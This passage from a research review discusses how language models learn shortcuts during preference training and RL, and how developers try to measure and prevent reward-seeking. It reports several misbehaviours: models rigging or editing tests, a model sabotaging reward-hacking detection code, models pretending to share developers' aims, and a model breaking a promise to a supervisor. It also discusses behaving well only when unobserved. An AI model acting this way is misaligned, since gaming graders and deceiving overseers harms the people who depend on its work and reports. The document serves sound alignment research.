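Swapping answers between prompts is less promising for flattery. Liu and colleagues designed the method for features that depend only on the answer, such as length, but flattery also depends on the prompt. An answer that endorses one user's opinion is usually irrelevant to another user's, so moving it to a different prompt removes the flattery instead of balancing it across winning and losing answers. Under its original prompt, the flattering answer still wins, and it also beats the off-topic answers brought in from other prompts.

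### Reversing pairs that differ only in style

Some preference data already contain many ties in which one of two equally correct answers is misleadingly labelled the loser. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) studied models that had learned facts from a collection of documents. A common recipe for DPO treats a reference answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. About two thirds of the "losing" answers in one of the paper's datasets, and 85% in another, were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO makes these correct answers less likely.

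One method uses a language model to find the pairs that differ only in style, then reverses their labels. If a share $p$ of the pairs differs factually, each reversed pair gets the weight $p/(1-p)$. With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is $2/3$, and the pushes towards the reference style add up to $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$. Tie training would instead label the style-only pairs at random, which adds no push towards either style at the start but leaves the push from the two factual pairs in place. The pushes cancel exactly only at the start of training, and this assumes the style difference is the same in every pair.

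On questions about long stories, the model scored 56.2% before preference training. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% at best, a method that corrects only for length reached 57.3%, and style-debiased DPO reached 59.2%. Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.6% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over the length-only method is uncertain. The difference between ordinary and style-debiased DPO was much clearer on facts that change over time, where ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 73.8% and style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. Yamamoto and Kawahara tested factual recall, where a judge can check which answers are correct, but it would be harder to decide whether two pieces of advice differ only in flattery.

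Developers can also repair a reward model after training. *HARVE* (2026) finds directions in the model's internal representation that correspond to known ways of earning undeserved reward, then removes them from the final scoring layer. It needs a small set of matched good and bad answers but no further training. In tests on eight reward models, it did better than fine-tuning and preserved the models' general ability.

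### Whether the training method matters

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on data with planted shortcuts. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce good answers without showing it bad ones. DPO uses pairs of a better and a worse answer, and KTO uses answers individually marked good or bad. The researchers put the shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the training data and tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives accuracy at 10% and then at 90%, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

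| Task and shortcut | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Arithmetic: every correct answer is from 1 to 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions on a document: correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions on a document: the answer is late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
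| Questions on a document: the right reply is "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

No method was best on every task. DPO and KTO were more accurate on arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning was usually more accurate on documents but also had the largest drops there. DPO's accuracy never fell by more than about three points, including on three instruction-following tasks not shown in the table. DPO may be less prone to learning shortcuts, or it may only have changed the models less.

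The small drops for DPO are consistent with the hotel results because the two tests measure different things. In the hotel test, the model had to choose between two options, and following the reversed shortcuts led it to the wrong one. Shuieh and colleagues scored whether the model's own answers were correct. A model could learn to put a needless date in every answer and still be right each time, so its accuracy would not reveal the habit.

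## Does more varied safety training stop a language model learning the wrong goal?

More varied safety training can help a language model behave well in kinds of situation its training didn't cover. It is much less likely to stop a model from learning to seek its grader's approval, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will approve earns full reward however varied the training is. Researchers have also tried rewording the training prompts and removing concepts from the model's internal activations. Both methods reduced bad behaviour in tests, but both require developers to know what they are guarding against.

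### How a goal can be a shortcut

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning (RL), a grader scores each attempt at a task. The grader may be a set of software tests, a reward model or another language model. As long as the grader scores correctly, doing the task well and getting a high score earn the same reward, so the model could learn to pursue either. CoinRun had the same ambiguity between reaching the coin and running to the right.

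In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it has learned about the grader's preferences. Reward hacking, by contrast, means earning a high reward through actions that the developers did not intend.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses examples to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. One game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the agent had no concept of a grader. A coding model might consider rigging the tests, then refrain because a grader would probably notice. That model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking, and its good behaviour could end once it predicts that nobody is checking. A model that rigs the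 tests because it expects a higher score is doing both.

Developers can make counterexamples to most shortcuts, for instance by moving the coin, but they can't make one for seeking approval. It would have to be an attempt that the grader approves of but that earns a low reward, which is impossible because the reward is the grader's verdict. Seeking approval therefore matches the reward in 100% of the data, and adding examples doesn't change this because the same grader scores them. If the grader sometimes approves of bad work, the reward favours seeking approval over doing the task.

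Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training data, the standard remedy for shortcuts, may not work on a reward-seeking model. Training can penalise such a model only when it mispredicts what the grader will reward, and further training usually corrects those mistakes.

### How far training examples reach

More varied safety training is more promising when a model behaves well in some situations but does not carry that behaviour over to others. A former neural-network researcher makes this case in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay from January 2026. Using the example of a network that recognises forks, the researcher compares training data to an island and considers how far each new situation lies from it.

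Most safety tests are close to a model's training data, just as a new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is close to the forks a network was trained on. If the network trained on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is new but surrounded by training examples. A six-tined fork has a familiar material and shape, but its number of tines is outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far from anything in the training data. A chatbot relied on to run the world would be about as far from its own training data.

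The essay proposes adding training examples in two ways. One is to cover more kinds of decision, especially high-stakes ones:

- A user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster.
- A strong argument concludes that the model's real goal differs from the one in its instructions.
- The model could influence people so that the world runs in a way most of them would prefer.

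Safety training can also vary details that should not affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the prompt. Robotics researchers have done something similar by varying wall colours and lighting in simulations, which helped robots cope with real rooms. The author expects that even a small proportion of such examples could help while using few extra resources.

The author also sees a risk in training a model to reach particular conclusions about its own goals. Suppose developers trained a model to reason well and to seek power ruthlessly, then finally trained it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power. The model might reason that this conclusion was mistaken. More examples of the conclusion would not remove its conflict with the rest of the training.

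#### Objections to the proposal

One commenter pointed out that Anthropic seems to have tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became more aware of being tested. The author agreed that the attempt appeared to have backfired, and suggested that the training examples were too few and too similar in form. If so, the model had learned to use signs of a test as a shortcut for deciding when to behave well. More varied settings might weaken that shortcut, but a request to help prevent a disaster is so unusual that it may look like a test in any setting.

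Another commenter asked where the good answers would come from. The commenter argued that if developers had a process that reliably made good decisions in new situations, they could use it directly, and that training on superficial answers would achieve little. The author replied that a trained model is cheaper to run than a long decision process, and that trained habits might be harder for a capable model to disregard than instructions in a prompt.

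The hardest question was which dimensions to vary in the training data. Tines are easy to count, but nobody has a comparable list of the situations a language model might meet. There are so many possible dimensions that covering slightly more of them could spread the examples far more thinly. The author conceded that nobody knows how to do this well. The author also noted that training for honesty might instead teach a model to be honest only when someone can tell. Examples whose answers the grader can check would not show which of the two the model had learned.

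### Experiments with more varied safety training

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tested whether training on good behaviour in realistic scenarios carries over to new ones. They tried to replicate an OpenAI result with open models and their own data. The scenarios targeted traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 attempts in total.

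After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did better on the same traits in subject areas the training had left out. It also improved on general alignment tests and resisted prompts that told it to adopt a harmful persona. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

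The results support the idea that good behaviour can spread beyond the training examples. But a capable reward-seeking model would also do well on tests it recognised as tests, so better scores do not show which goal a model has learned.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model whose training had clearly gone wrong. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail.

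The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. More varied safety training was an effective remedy. This fits the island picture, since the effect of the chat examples did not extend to agent tasks. The remedy is limited, however, because developers have to discover which situations their training has missed, and good behaviour in chat gives them little warning.

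### Rewording the training prompt

The Anthropic study also tested inoculation prompting, which rewords the training prompt so that bad behaviour counts as requested or acceptable. Adding a line that permitted reward hacking reduced final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases.

According to Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, the method is meant to work because training reinforces both an action and the motivation behind it. If the prompt permits cheating, a model can cheat because it is following instructions, so training strengthens instruction-following instead of a general drive to beat the grader. The companion models for text classifiers weaken the incentive to learn a shortcut in a similar way.

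Inoculation prompting needs no new examples and no change to the reward. But developers must know in which environments the model is likely to cheat, so that they can word the permission to cheat correctly. The model also still cheats during training, so a developer who wants working code has to fix the tests.

Puria worries mainly that nobody can yet predict which motivation training will strengthen. The new prompt might reinforce reward-seeking and tie it to certain features of the training environments, so that the model would look well behaved wherever those features were absent. Højmark and colleagues also call inoculation prompting a partial remedy, and cite later work on misalignment that stays hidden until a particular context triggers it.

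### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning changes the model's internal activations during training, without changing the data. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). In one test, they applied it to a known problem in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

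The method works as follows:

1. Search the model's activations for directions that might represent concepts. One way is to compare activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning and find the directions that account for most of the change. Another is to use a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the earlier work with fifty labels.
2. Look at the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts.
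3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data, removing the selected directions from its activations throughout.
4. Stop removing them once training is over, and use the model normally.

If $v_1, \dots, v_k$ are the selected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the third step replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k}(h\cdot v_j)\,v_j.$$

Suppose an activation is $2 \times \text{code} + 3 \times \text{malice}$, where the two directions are at right angles. Removing the malice direction leaves $h' = 2 \times \text{code}$. Changing the 3 to a 4 would not affect $h'$ or the loss, so the loss gives no gradient to strengthen the malice component. The model has to learn to write the code without relying on that component.

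In one of three tests, concept ablation made harmful answers about ten times rarer without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The other two tests used multiple-choice questions with planted shortcuts. The method's main advantage over adding data is that developers don't need counterexamples or data from the situations where they will use the model. However, they need to find the unwanted concept among the model's activations and recognise it. If they miss it, the model can still learn to rely on it, and if they choose too broad a direction, they may remove something the task needs.

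Reward-seeking may have a direction of this kind. Højmark and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic steered Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader. The steering changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the representation had been contributing to its scores. Removing it during training might therefore discourage reward-seeking. But a coding model must understand what tests are for, and that knowledge might overlap with its representation of the grader.

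### Why varied training could favour seeking reward

More variety in RL as a whole could make reward-seeking more likely. The argument starts from how RL makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of a model's attempts and earns $g$ more reward on average than the alternatives. On average, it then earns $(1-p)g$ more than the overall average, and the alternatives earn $pg$ less.

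GRPO, a widely used RL method, compares several attempts at the same prompt and reinforces each one according to how far it beats the group's average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this to estimate how fast a behaviour spreads. Write $L$ for the log-odds of the behaviour, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Its rate of change is approximately

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training set-up. The behaviour spreads faster when it earns more extra reward and when it is already fairly common. With the same reward advantage, a behaviour that starts at 10% reaches 50% about eight times sooner than one that starts at 1%.

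The developers of the Beam model fitted the constant to one training run and used the equation to predict other runs. A behaviour's starting frequency and reward advantage together predicted its later frequency more accurately than starting frequency alone. The equation also predicted how far changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour. This is evidence that changing the objective has predictable effects, at least on misbehaviour that the reward function can detect.

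*Physics of RL* extends this kind of model to many training environments. A trick that works in one environment may be useless in the others, but reasoning about what the grader will reward could help in all of them. Suppose that practice at reward-seeking in one environment counts a fifth as much in every other environment, while practice at a local trick counts only a fiftieth as much. If these effects simply add up, the two learning speeds with $N$ environments are multiplied by

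$$1 + 0.2(N-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 + 0.02(N-1).$$

With 11 environments, reward-seeking is learned 3 times as fast as with one, and local tricks 1.2 times as fast. With 101 environments, reward-seeking is learned 21 times as fast and local tricks 3 times as fast. In simulations of the full model, more variety allowed reward-seeking to dominate after training even when it had been rarer at the start. This happened only when reward-seeking gave better results on average than local tricks and transferred between environments at least as well.

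Those simulations did not involve a language model. They also rest on strong assumptions, including that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not improve reward-seeking attempts. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small, specially trained language models.

The basic argument for more varied training is that it gives a model fewer chances to learn tricks that work in only one environment. Dividing 100,000 training attempts equally among ten environments gives each one 10,000, while dividing them among a thousand gives each one only 100. The model then has 100 attempts in which to learn a trick that works in a single environment, but still has all 100,000 in which to learn a strategy that works everywhere.

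In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for such questions, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL.

Apollo Research reports that the researchers verified the framework on different RL pipelines and models. This supports the account of how traits spread, but does not by itself show that varied training produces reward-seeking models.

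Doing the task as the developers intended also works on every task. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly noted that arithmetic transfers well between tasks without being reward-seeking. More varied training should therefore favour reward-seeking over honest work only if reward-seeking gets more reward or is easier to learn. It may well get more reward when graders are easy to fool. But if a model still needs task-specific skills to satisfy each grader, thinking about the grader may add little.

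Another commenter suggested rewarding answers that stay on task and do not try to game the environment. This would be a shortcut penalty, but another grader would have to judge which answers qualify. A reward-seeking model could learn to satisfy that grader too.

### Measuring reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Good behaviour looks the same whichever goal produces it, so Højmark and colleagues tested what happened when they changed what a model was told about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behaviour and the developer's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies could not imitate an example.

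They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could not finish its coding task without it. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
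|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column compares log-odds because percentages near 0% or 100% have little room to change. The later version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader from the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 versions, covering every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during RL. Preferences in pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

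To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four coding tests. It did lean more towards users than the original model had, and the researchers think it had learned its intended preference poorly.

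They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by rewarding solutions that passed coding tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, the effect of the grader's stated preference on how often the model made one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster.

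The o3 results come from a single training run and show how reward-seeking changed with the amount of RL, not with its variety. They support the claim that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not the prediction that more varied environments make it grow faster. The tests also used mostly short coding tasks, which may not represent longer tasks.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear, perhaps because Olmo 3's RL training did not teach it to seek reward.

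The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times to get reliable results, so they warn that a negative result on a new model is ambiguous. vigji published the code, documents and test outputs, so other researchers can check whether the documents changed what Olmo 3 had learned about its grader.
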